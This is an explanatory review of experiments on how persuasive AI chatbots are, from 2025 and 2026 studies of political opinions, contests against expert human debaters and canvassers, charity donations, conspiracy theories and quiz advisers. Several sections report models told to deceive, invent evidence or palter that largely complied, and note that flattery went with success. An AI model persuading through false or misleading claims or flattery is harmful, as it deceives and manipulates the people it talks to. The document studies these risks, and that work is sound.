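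The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81 percent did.

Accuracy usually fell where persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 percent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate. This version was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor. The reward model reduced the accuracy of open models by 2.2 points. By contrast, training on successful conversations made the same models almost 5 points more accurate but no more persuasive.

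The falsehoods do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told one large model to use fabricated information, and its persuasive effect did not increase. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But they also found no sign in any of the experiments that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they took the total number of claims into account. Models made to supply more facts probably can't readily produce enough true ones, so they add false ones.

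### The most persuasive configuration

Someone who wanted to change opinions would use all the effective methods together. To estimate the combined effect, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict how persuasive each combination of language model, instructions, post-training and personalisation would be. They then picked the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and looked at what had actually happened in them.

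| | Average conversation | Most persuasive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect, all participants | 9.4 pp | 15.9 pp |
| Persuasive effect, initial opponents | 15.2 pp | 26.1 pp |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives a rough idea of what a participant read. The average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim and five accurate ones. The most persuasive conversations contained more of both, about seven inaccurate claims and sixteen accurate ones, and participants had no easy way to tell which claims were accurate.

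Opponents moved further partly because their ratings had more room to rise, since someone who already rates a policy at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points. Even so, an average shift of 26 points would leave many opponents undecided or mildly in favour.

### Voters and candidates

Hause Lin, one of Hackenburg's co-authors, led a companion study published in Nature the same month. He and his colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. They ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, and one in Massachusetts on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

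The American conversations increased support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100 (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Opponents of the candidate moved more than supporters. For example, likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). About a third of the effect remained a month later. Conversations about policy worked better than those about personality, and of the 27 rhetorical strategies that Lin and colleagues examined, supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success. Most of the models' claims were accurate, but in all three countries the claims for right-leaning candidates were less accurate than those for left-leaning ones.

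On the same kind of question, a chatbot did about two or three times as well as the advertisements that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested, which moved ratings by a little over 1 point, but the chatbot took several minutes and an advertisement perhaps one. The British figures were much larger, and the psychedelics experiment produced effects of 10 points or more. The subject may explain much of the gap between the small effects of advertisements and the large effects of chatbots on policy opinions, because most voters have firm opinions about a presidential candidate but have thought much less about most policies.

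### Newer models against campaign advertisements

Neither of these two studies included human persuaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an August 2025 experiment that did. Some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower tuition fees at state colleges. Others discussed the same proposal with one of four chatbots. The video raised the share of people who supported the proposal by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. On the minimum wage, the chatbots shifted 13.6 percent of people, compared with 5.9 percent for an advertisement, although Chen and colleagues adapted the advertisement estimate from an earlier experiment.

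These figures count people who crossed from one side to the other, so they can't be compared with shifts on a 100-point scale. The advertisement's 13.5 points is far more than campaign advertisements usually achieve, which shows how much the results depend on the set-up. The comparison is between a video of a minute or less and a conversation in which the chatbot typically wrote over 600 words. It shows that a chatbot can do better than a common campaign tool, but not that it can do better than a person in conversation.

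In November 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which newer models argued against whatever the participant already believed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive overall and Grok 4 the least, with GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 in between. On the minimum wage, for example, Claude changed the minds of 16.7 percent of participants and Grok changed the minds of 10.7 percent. The two experiments had 19,145 participants in total.

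Chen and colleagues also reused the fact-based instructions from the British experiments and found no overall benefit. The instructions seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. To find out why, they had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no detectable connection with attitude change. Suggesting practical steps, such as phoning a state representative, had the strongest positive connection, and GPT-5 did this most when it wasn't told to rely on facts. But the attitude change may have led to the suggestions, if models are more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already changing their mind.

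These findings make it less certain that supplying facts generally makes chatbots more persuasive. They do not contradict the British results outright, because citing a named source or a statistic is different from making many checkable claims, and the newer models may include plenty of facts without being asked. Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly by forbidding the model to use facts and evidence, which made it less persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation generally.

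### Why a meta-analysis found no difference

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies that had compared models directly with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. Since the studies used different scales, they expressed each result as a standardised difference, Hedges' g, which is approximately

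g = (average result for AI − average result for humans) ÷ standard deviation of the results

A value of 0.2 counts by convention as a small difference. The combined estimate was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This does not conflict with the British experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared talking with a model to having no persuasive conversation. A model could move people by 9.4 percentage points in that comparison and still be no more persuasive than a human.

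The findings of Hölbling and colleagues conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, probably largely because the models differ in age. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. Of their 12 estimates, five concerned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, early models that wrote single short messages, and two more concerned single messages by GPT-4. The short format cannot be the only reason for the conflict. Almost half of the participants came from an earlier experiment by Chen, Kalla, Le and others, in which people had conversations with an older Claude model, and it was about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. When the researchers repeated the comparison with newer models in a very similar set-up, the newer models were more persuasive than the advertisements. That result rests on two policies and very few advertisements, so a different choice of either could change the size of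 the lead.

The results behind the average of 0.02 also vary considerably. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The choice of model, the format and the subject together accounted for most of it, but 12 estimates are too few to show how much each contributed.

### Reasonable listeners with bad information

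Some of the results are what a defender of human vigilance would hope for. As Mercier would expect, the models were generally more persuasive when they used evidence than when they told stories or appealed to moral values. Giving the models personal data about participants, which might have let them exploit individual weaknesses, added little. Overall, the models persuaded people by giving them what appeared to be reasons.

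But listeners can only check a claim against what they already know. If the most persuasive conversations lasted the usual nine minutes, they contained a new claim every 24 seconds, often about policies the participant had probably thought little about. Content vigilance is of little use then, so listeners must rely mainly on whether the speaker seems competent. Among people, a ready supply of specific facts is a fairly good sign of competence, since someone who knows nothing about a subject usually runs out of details. A language model can keep producing details after it has run out of accurate ones, and 30 percent of the claims in the most persuasive conversations were wrong. The experiments cannot show how far participants weighed each claim and how far they simply trusted a speaker who made so many.

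Participants in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). That should have put them on their guard, but the AI still changed their views. Researchers told the British participants only afterwards that the models had been arguing to persuade and that such systems can be inaccurate. A month after that warning, more than a third of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. The rest had faded, as the effects of political messages usually do, but the follow-up cannot show whether people had rejected what they heard or merely forgotten it.

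## The 2026 contests between AI and expert human persuaders

The 2025 experiments left open whether a chatbot could persuade people better than a skilled human could. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. Their 295 human persuaders included world debating champions and professional fundraisers, and the experiments comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers registered their designs and main analyses in advance, so they could not choose the main analyses to suit the results.

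### How the contest worked

In three of the experiments, the conversations concerned ten positions on British policy, each of which mentioned a drawback. One was that Britain should raise the state pension age, although some people with demanding jobs would then have to work into their late sixties. As in the 2025 experiments, the participants came from Prolific and rated their agreement with a position before and after a conversation. They earned about £12 an hour. Software randomly assigned each participant to talk with a human persuader, an AI model, or, as a control, ChatGPT-4o on a non-political topic.

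A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or a machine, which a vigilant listener would want to know. The experiments were therefore a fuller test of how well people check a message than of how well they check its source.

The AI persuaders were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. All had instructions to supply information, the approach that had worked best in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive, but the main results are averages over several models, so they understate what it achieved.

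### The human persuaders

Hackenburg's team first recruited 132 ordinary Prolific workers as a baseline. They had no preparation and earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth.

To find talented amateurs, the researchers ran a three-week knockout tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations over four rounds. Those who changed attitudes most advanced. The researchers invited about the top tenth to compete against the AI, and 87 took part. They earned £24 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their persuasiveness relative to the AI's, so someone half as persuasive as the AI would get £7.50.

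The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. They had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and about five practice conversations, along with the same prizes and bonuses as the tournament winners. They also voted on which policy positions to argue, and everyone else used those positions.

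The last group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The researchers paid them £140 an hour, offered them the same top prizes and sent them the topics a week ahead.

### AI's lead

The AI models moved attitudes by about 13 percentage points more than the control conversation did, and no human group came close. The table includes the debaters' second attempt, after coaching. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values for AI's lead that fit the data reasonably well.

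| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp | 2.5 to 5.7 |

If withstanding a persuader means being little affected, the participants did not withstand the AI, and they did not withstand the humans very well either. An untrained stranger moved them by almost 5 points in a text chat, several times the typical effect of a campaign advertisement on opinions of a presidential candidate. A good debater had about two thirds of the AI's effect. Much of the difference between these results and the weak effects of political advertising therefore seems to come from the conversation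 and the subject, with the AI adding a few more points.

AI's lead over humans held on all ten policies, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points, and in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups that the researchers examined. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked with humans. People who knew more about the issue were slightly better protected from AI's extra persuasiveness. Its lead was 5.4 points among them and 7.0 points among those who knew relatively little.

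Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, because an average could hide a few exceptional individuals. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, with the 43 coached debaters counted twice. None exceeded AI's effect, and the highest, 9.9 points for a coached debater, was 4.0 points below it.

Most persuaders held only about 8 to 25 conversations, so someone could look outstanding through luck. The researchers therefore used a standard method that pulls extreme results towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 results were better than AI's by a statistically significant margin, whereas chance would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as good as AI. The data make it very unlikely that many debaters could match AI. They are much less informative about whether one person in several thousand could, because the statistical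 model assumes that talent follows a bell curve, and a rare genius might not fit it.

### Coaching the debaters

Human players of board games have improved by studying machines that beat them, and persuaders might do the same. For their second experiment, the researchers brought back 43 of the debaters and gave each eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI and read its instructions. They could also review their own earlier conversations, including how far each one had persuaded the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point.

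The debaters did change their style, writing messages that were 19 percent longer and making about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation (up from roughly three to between four and five). But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), a gain the researchers could not distinguish from zero, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

Some of the debaters might have gained more from months of practice than from an eight-hour course. But the tool could not help with the fact that they wrote shorter replies than the AI and took longer to write them. In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and started arriving in under a second.

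### Slowing the AI down

To find out how much this difference in throughput mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models write at a debater's pace. They delayed each reply by about 92 seconds and aimed for an average length of 51 words. The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely, some writing too much and others too little. The researchers corrected for this by giving each model a new target every day:

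new target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already complete. Suppose E is 50 words and a model has averaged 60 words over the first half of its conversations. Its new target is (50 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5, or 40 words, which brings its final average back to 50.

When AI was restricted to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Unrestricted AI beat the restricted version by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5). Conversations with both versions lasted the same number of turns, so the loss did not come from shorter conversations.

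Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, describes this experiment as adding boosts for the humans and handicaps for the AI until the two sides matched. That is a fair description of the result, but the handicap also helped isolate the effect of throughput. With throughput equalised, the models were about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters. *This House Debates AI* (2026) reports a similar result in a different format. An older model, Llama 3.1 405B, took part in 100 Oxford-style debates with 20 experienced debaters, and raters who did not know who had written what judged it the winner in 51.2 percent of them. It scored higher than the humans on clarity and confidence but about the same on evidence and originality.

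The slowing experiment bears on the worry that machines can produce inputs outside the range for which human vigilance evolved. The AI did exceed the human range in speed, since nobody can compose 300 relevant words in a second. People have been reading long, well-informed texts for centuries, but they are not used to getting one immediately in answer to an objection they have just made.

The rules also limited how much the humans could write. To keep AI-written text out of the humans' messages, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and they prevented human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. Outside the laboratory, a fundraiser can paste in a prepared answer. Typing also limited the debaters to about 34 words a minute, while people ordinarily speak at around 150. An AI can't speak much faster than that and remain intelligible, so its advantage in quantity might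 largely vanish in a spoken conversation. The researchers did not test speech. They note that humans may do better, or worse, when they can use their voice and presence, but they also cite large studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and skilled listening added nothing.

### Whether the number of claims explains the lead

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI wins mainly because it delivers more information. Unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, or one every 23 seconds, and the slowed AI made about 12. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasive effect, an even closer fit than in 2025. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

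Participants' ratings of their partners support the same conclusion. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points. The slower AI seemed more human to them, but this evidently did not make up for the lost information.

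This evidence is stronger than the corresponding result from 2025 because the researchers changed the AI's throughput and randomly assigned listeners to the fast or slow version. But the slow version made fewer claims, kept people waiting a minute and a half between messages, and had much less room to develop an argument. Any of these differences could have reduced its effect. A cleaner test would vary only the number of claims and keep length and speed constant.

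The tie with the coached debaters does not fit the explanation well. The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the debaters between four and five, yet they were equally persuasive. If each claim had added as much persuasion as it seems to in the comparison between fast and slow AI, the slowed AI should have won by 3 to 4 points. Either the debaters made up the difference in some other way, perhaps by choosing better points, or the delays and short messages hurt the AI for reasons unrelated to the number of claims. There is a hint of this in the paper's analysis. When it includes the slowed AI, humans are 1.4 points more persuasive than machines that make the same number of claims, although the confidence interval just includes zero.

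The debaters gained little from coaching, which is easier to reconcile with the explanation. By the same calculation, making 54 percent more claims should have added only about one and a half points, well within the margin of error of their actual gain.

AI's lead in these conversations probably comes mainly from its throughput, which probably matters in large part because it lets AI make more claims.

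### Errors that listeners did not notice

Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who argues that the findings are good news about human reasonableness because, if persuaders need evidence, what people can come to believe will ultimately depend on what someone can reasonably claim about reality.

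His argument requires listeners to be able to tell good evidence from bad. To check the persuaders' accuracy, the researchers used an automated system that extracted the claims from every message and compared them with information on the web. Some models were more accurate on average than the humans, and others were far less accurate. If people could sense inaccuracy, they should have been more suspicious of partners who got more wrong. But the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate explained only about 0.25% of the variation in how strongly people suspected that partner of lying (r = 0.05).

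This may be the most troubling number in the paper for human vigilance. People can withstand a persuader, in the sense of accepting its true claims more readily than its false ones, only if they notice some difference between the two, and there is little sign here that they did. This fits what Sperber and colleagues conceded about lie detection.

There are several reasons to treat this result with caution. Automated fact-checking makes mistakes, which weaken any correlation. People may also notice an error but attribute it to ignorance rather than dishonesty. The inaccuracies were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the persuaders could have hidden a real reaction to them. However, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised test that points in the same direction, with no consistent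 advantage for the truth.

A weaker version of Stafford's point still holds. People seem to ask for reasons before they change their minds, which protects them from much crude manipulation. But false reasons can meet that demand if they look true. Whether people end up better informed depends on how accurate the model they talk to is, and on what they would otherwise have read or heard. As Hackenburg and colleagues note, much human political advocacy is selective or misleading too.

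### Asking for money

The fourth study asked people to donate money because moving a slider on a survey requires no sacrifice, and because earlier experiments had suggested that a chatbot's effect on attitudes poorly predicts its effect on behaviour. The contest should have favoured the humans. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from the firm AppcoUK, whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with one of these canvassers, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI about something unrelated. They then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. The researchers instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

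Compared with the control group, people who talked with a canvasser gave about 6 pence more and people who talked with Claude gave about 17 pence more. The difference was 10.8 pence (confidence interval 6.4 to 15.1). Claude persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

On these averages, Claude was about 2.7 times as effective as the canvassers. This ratio is much less certain than the difference, because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from zero to almost 13 pence. Participants also rated Claude above the canvassers on every persuasive technique the researchers asked about, including six that nobody had told it to use. For example, they thought it did more to help them plan how to act. Such uniform ratings may partly reflect a good general impression, since people who enjoy a conversation tend to rate everything about it highly.

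The donation study shows that AI's advantage extends beyond survey answers. But as Linch objects, donations of a fraction of a pound may tell us little about serious financial decisions. The participants were also giving away money they had just received. Working canvassers ask people for their own money, and people have more reason to be careful when they may lose more. The researchers agree that results could differ for votes, for large or regular donations, and for compliance with public health policy.

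These models were better than skilled humans at two tasks, arguing about policy and raising small donations, both in typed conversations with strangers. A superhuman persuader would have to win in many more settings. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the models might not beat persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, such as friends messaging friends. Source vigilance normally relies on that kind of reputation, which neither the models nor the human persuaders had in the experiments.

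The participants had also agreed to take part, for pay. Stafford notes that people can refuse a 14-minute conversation, and can resist persuasion by not opening themselves to it. Refusal protects people when they recognise a persuader, but it does less for someone who has gone to a chatbot for help with something else.

### Several months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants back, a median of ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and about five months after the later ones. People who had discussed policy rated the same positions again, and those from the donation study received a new £1 bonus to keep or give away.

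By the follow-up, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen by about 85 percent, from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. In the 2025 experiments, more than a third of the effect remained after a month, so the decline seems to have continued after that. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, and the people who responded to it may differ from those who did not.

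People withstood these persuaders fairly well in the sense that they recovered afterwards. As in 2025, though, the follow-up cannot show whether they rejected what they had heard or forgot it, because it did not compare opinions based on accurate claims with opinions based on false ones. If people forget sound arguments as quickly as bad ones, they avoid lasting deception only because they also fail to learn.

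Fading also protects people only if they do nothing irreversible first. The participants who gave money to Save the Children did not get it back when the effect wore off, and a voter whom a chatbot persuades the day before an election will probably still be persuaded when voting. A persuader can also return to renew a fading effect. A campaign has to pay each time it repeats an advertisement, but many people already talk with chatbots every week of their own accord. Hackenburg and colleagues never had the same persuader return to a person about the same issue, and they name repeated conversations as a question for future work.

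## Whether people resist false claims better than true ones

We can't judge vigilance from the size of a persuasive effect alone, because vigilant people can still be persuaded of many things, provided those things are true. A better test is whether people accept true claims more readily than false ones, a difference researchers call a truth advantage. They can measure it by having the same persuader argue for the truth with some people and for a falsehood with others. Mercier's view of vigilance implies that there should be a truth advantage, since true claims usually have better arguments to support them.

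### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The largest test grew out of *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which 2,190 Americans described to GPT-4 Turbo a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The model then argued against the theory. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and Nieman Lab reported that the effect was just as large two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the model's claims true and none false.

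That effect lasted far better than the opinion shifts in the British political experiments. True beliefs may be more durable, but the subjects were also very different. Nobody in the 2024 study tried to persuade people of a conspiracy theory.

In 2026, Costello and colleagues tested whether people resist false claims better than true ones. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about, rating its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100, which left room to move either way. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against the theory. In all but the third experiment, the model was allowed to invent evidence. An automated check rated about 91 percent of the theories false and 2 percent true, so arguing for a theory usually meant arguing for a falsehood. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned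 them that what they read might be inaccurate.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points |
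| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points |

The experiments had no control group, so these are changes from before the conversation to after it. In earlier work with the same method, people who talked with an AI about something else hardly changed their beliefs.

When GPT-4o was free to lie, it was about as effective arguing for the conspiracy theory as against it. The confidence intervals are consistent with an advantage for the truth of at most 1 point in the first experiment and just under 4 in the second. Among the newer models, Gemini was more effective arguing for the truth, while Claude and Grok were slightly more effective arguing for the conspiracy theory.

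The averages hide a difference in how often people changed their minds by a large amount. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it, and the later experiments showed the same pattern. The truth may therefore be better at changing people's minds completely. However, participants in the first experiment started at 55 on average, so more of them had room to fall by 40 points than to rise by that much.

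People did not seem to sense that the model arguing for a theory was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger than those of the model arguing against it, and thought they learned more from them that was new. They rated the two models as equally unbiased. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people the model had misled and by 0.37 among the others. A pooled analysis of all four experiments found slightly higher ratings for the model arguing against the theory, so people may not generally prefer the misleading one. People who already trusted AI changed their beliefs more in both directions, which suggests that trust makes people easier to inform and to mislead.

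### Corrections and a demand for accuracy

After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably given them false information. A second model, which had the full transcript, then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started.

This is encouraging, because newly acquired false beliefs are evidently not hard to remove. But the correction came within minutes, from a model that had access to exactly what the persuader had said. The results would also look much the same if people agreed with whoever spoke last.

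In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for conspiracy theories, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent, and it became much less persuasive. Arguing against the theories worked about as well as before. Part of the drop in persuasiveness came from the model failing to support the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because the accurate facts it presented led it to argue the opposite.

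When the model did stick to its task, it still achieved 64 percent of the standard effect, mostly by stating suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would have explained them. This tactic, called paltering, is a problem for both content vigilance and fact-checkers because each claim can be true even when the conclusion is false. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations in the first two experiments, belief in the theory rose by about 11 points.

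GPT-5.2 behaved as though it had a similar rule built in. The researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories and allowed it to invent evidence, but it argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of conversations, and average belief fell by 14 points. Claude, Gemini and Grok mostly complied. Of the claims they made for the theories, 41 percent of Claude's were false, compared with 82 percent of Grok's and 89 percent of Gemini's. Claude was the most persuasive of the three and Gemini the least, so making more false claims did not obviously make a model more persuasive, although three models are too few to establish a pattern.

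Where the truth had a clear advantage in these experiments, it came from restrictions on the speaker. The listeners supplied little of it.

### What people would tell others

In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to publish it. Debunking the theory changed their answers much more than promoting it did. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by less than 9 points, and after Gemini did so, there was no clear change.

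The difference persisted among people whose beliefs had not moved towards the model's position. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious in public because sharing false content can damage their reputation. That fits Sperber's argument that vigilant hearers keep speakers honest, since people seem to check a claim more carefully when they expect someone else to check it too.

This protection may not extend to every falsehood. Most people know that conspiracy theories are disreputable, whether or not they can refute them, but a false statistic about pension costs carries no such stigma, and people might share it freely. The posts were also imaginary, although earlier research has found that what people say they would share is a reasonable guide to what they do share.

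### A quiz with money at stake

Participants in the conspiracy experiments lost nothing by being wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave quiz takers and human persuaders a financial reason to try. They recruited 1,242 Americans, some of whom took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. The most accurate earned a £10 bonus on top of a £5 fee. Some took the quiz alone, and the rest chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant competing for a separate £10 bonus. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to steer the quiz taker towards the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

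A second study with 559 people tested the Chinese model DeepSeek v3. Questions on finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasting questions, which were about things like the weather in two weeks' time.

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | With honest persuasion | With deceptive persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

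Claude helped people more than the human persuaders did when it was honest, and harmed them more when it was deceptive. DeepSeek outperformed the humans only when it was deceptive. The DeepSeek comparison is weaker because the humans came from the earlier study, and the two studies shared only two types of question.

True claims had a larger effect than false ones relative to how much accuracy could rise or fall. People got 70 percent right on their own, so they had much more room to get worse than to improve. Honest Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points, eliminating about two fifths of the errors people made alone. Deceptive Claude lowered it by 15.1 points, turning about a fifth of their correct answers into errors. For DeepSeek, the figures were about a third and just under a quarter. Truth also had an advantage on this measure when the persuaders were human.

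The advantage may come from what quiz takers already knew rather than from an ability to detect lies. One question asked whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or "Lassie Armstrong", and anyone who knew the answer could ignore the persuader. People who were wrong were often guessing, so they had little reason to resist.

Quiz takers also became warier. Compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while compliance with its right answers did not clearly change. People who remained at least 80 percent confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed it less afterwards, and they seem to have learned from noticing its errors. However, this analysis was exploratory, and these people probably knew more to begin with.

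### Knowledge as the source of the advantage

If prior knowledge is what protects people, the truth advantage should disappear on questions where they have none. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found almost exactly this. They wrote 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge that were so hard that people did no better than chance. Participants answered them all, rated their confidence, and then discussed five with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in three experiments with students, and GPT-5 or another participant in a fourth with online workers.

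When the model disagreed with a participant and its earlier record offered no clue to whether it was telling the truth, it persuaded the participant 81 percent of the time with a true answer and 71 percent with a false one. The gap grew with the participant's initial confidence, from about 1 point at 50 percent confidence to about 17 points at 90 percent. Nearly all of this difference came from participants who were confident in a correct answer.

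Confidence doesn't reliably protect people, though, since 45 percent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. People also tend to consult an AI about things they don't know, where true claims had almost no advantage over false ones.

Discussion seems to help people tell true answers from false ones. In one experiment, some participants saw only a message giving what it called the correct answer, with no reasons. They accepted 25 percent of the true answers they had disagreed with and 32 percent of the false ones. Participants who discussed the question accepted 81 percent of the true answers and 48 percent of the false ones. A false position is harder to defend under questioning, and listeners evidently noticed some of that difficulty.

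Some of that strain was on the model's side, since GPT-4.5 occasionally gave up and admitted the truth, almost always when it was arguing for a falsehood. Without those conversations, the overall truth advantage is slightly too small to distinguish from chance, although the link with confidence remains. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations. In that experiment, human persuaders succeeded 65 percent of the time with true answers and 33 percent with false ones, compared with 78 and 63 percent for GPT-5. The gap for GPT-5 was only marginally significant, and the experiment was too small to show whether it was narrower than the gap for humans. If it was, the truth may have less of an advantage when persuaders are better.

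### Two readings of the evidence

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford takes the 2025 experiments as good news. He thinks they show that models have no magic words to unlock a person's mind and must persuade as people do, with evidence and arguments. He compares models to books, which people have been able to fill with lies for thousands of years, and says society has coped through discussion, journalism, fact-checking and contact with the facts. Stafford concedes that rival camps may misrepresent or invent facts to feed their models. But he expects people to stop trusting models that lie, and notes that anyone persuaded by one side will probably hear from the other.

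Costello and colleagues interpret their own results more pessimistically. They call persuasion by evidence "truth-blind" on the listener's side, because people can't check claims during a conversation and so respond to anything that looks like a fact.

Stafford is right that people want reasons. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation changed far more minds than a bare answer, and when Costello and colleagues made the model stick to accurate claims, it lost most of its power to persuade people of false claims. But reasons are not the only thing that persuades people. In the conversations Jones and colleagues analysed, models that flattered the participant in their first message succeeded more often, although this was only a correlation.

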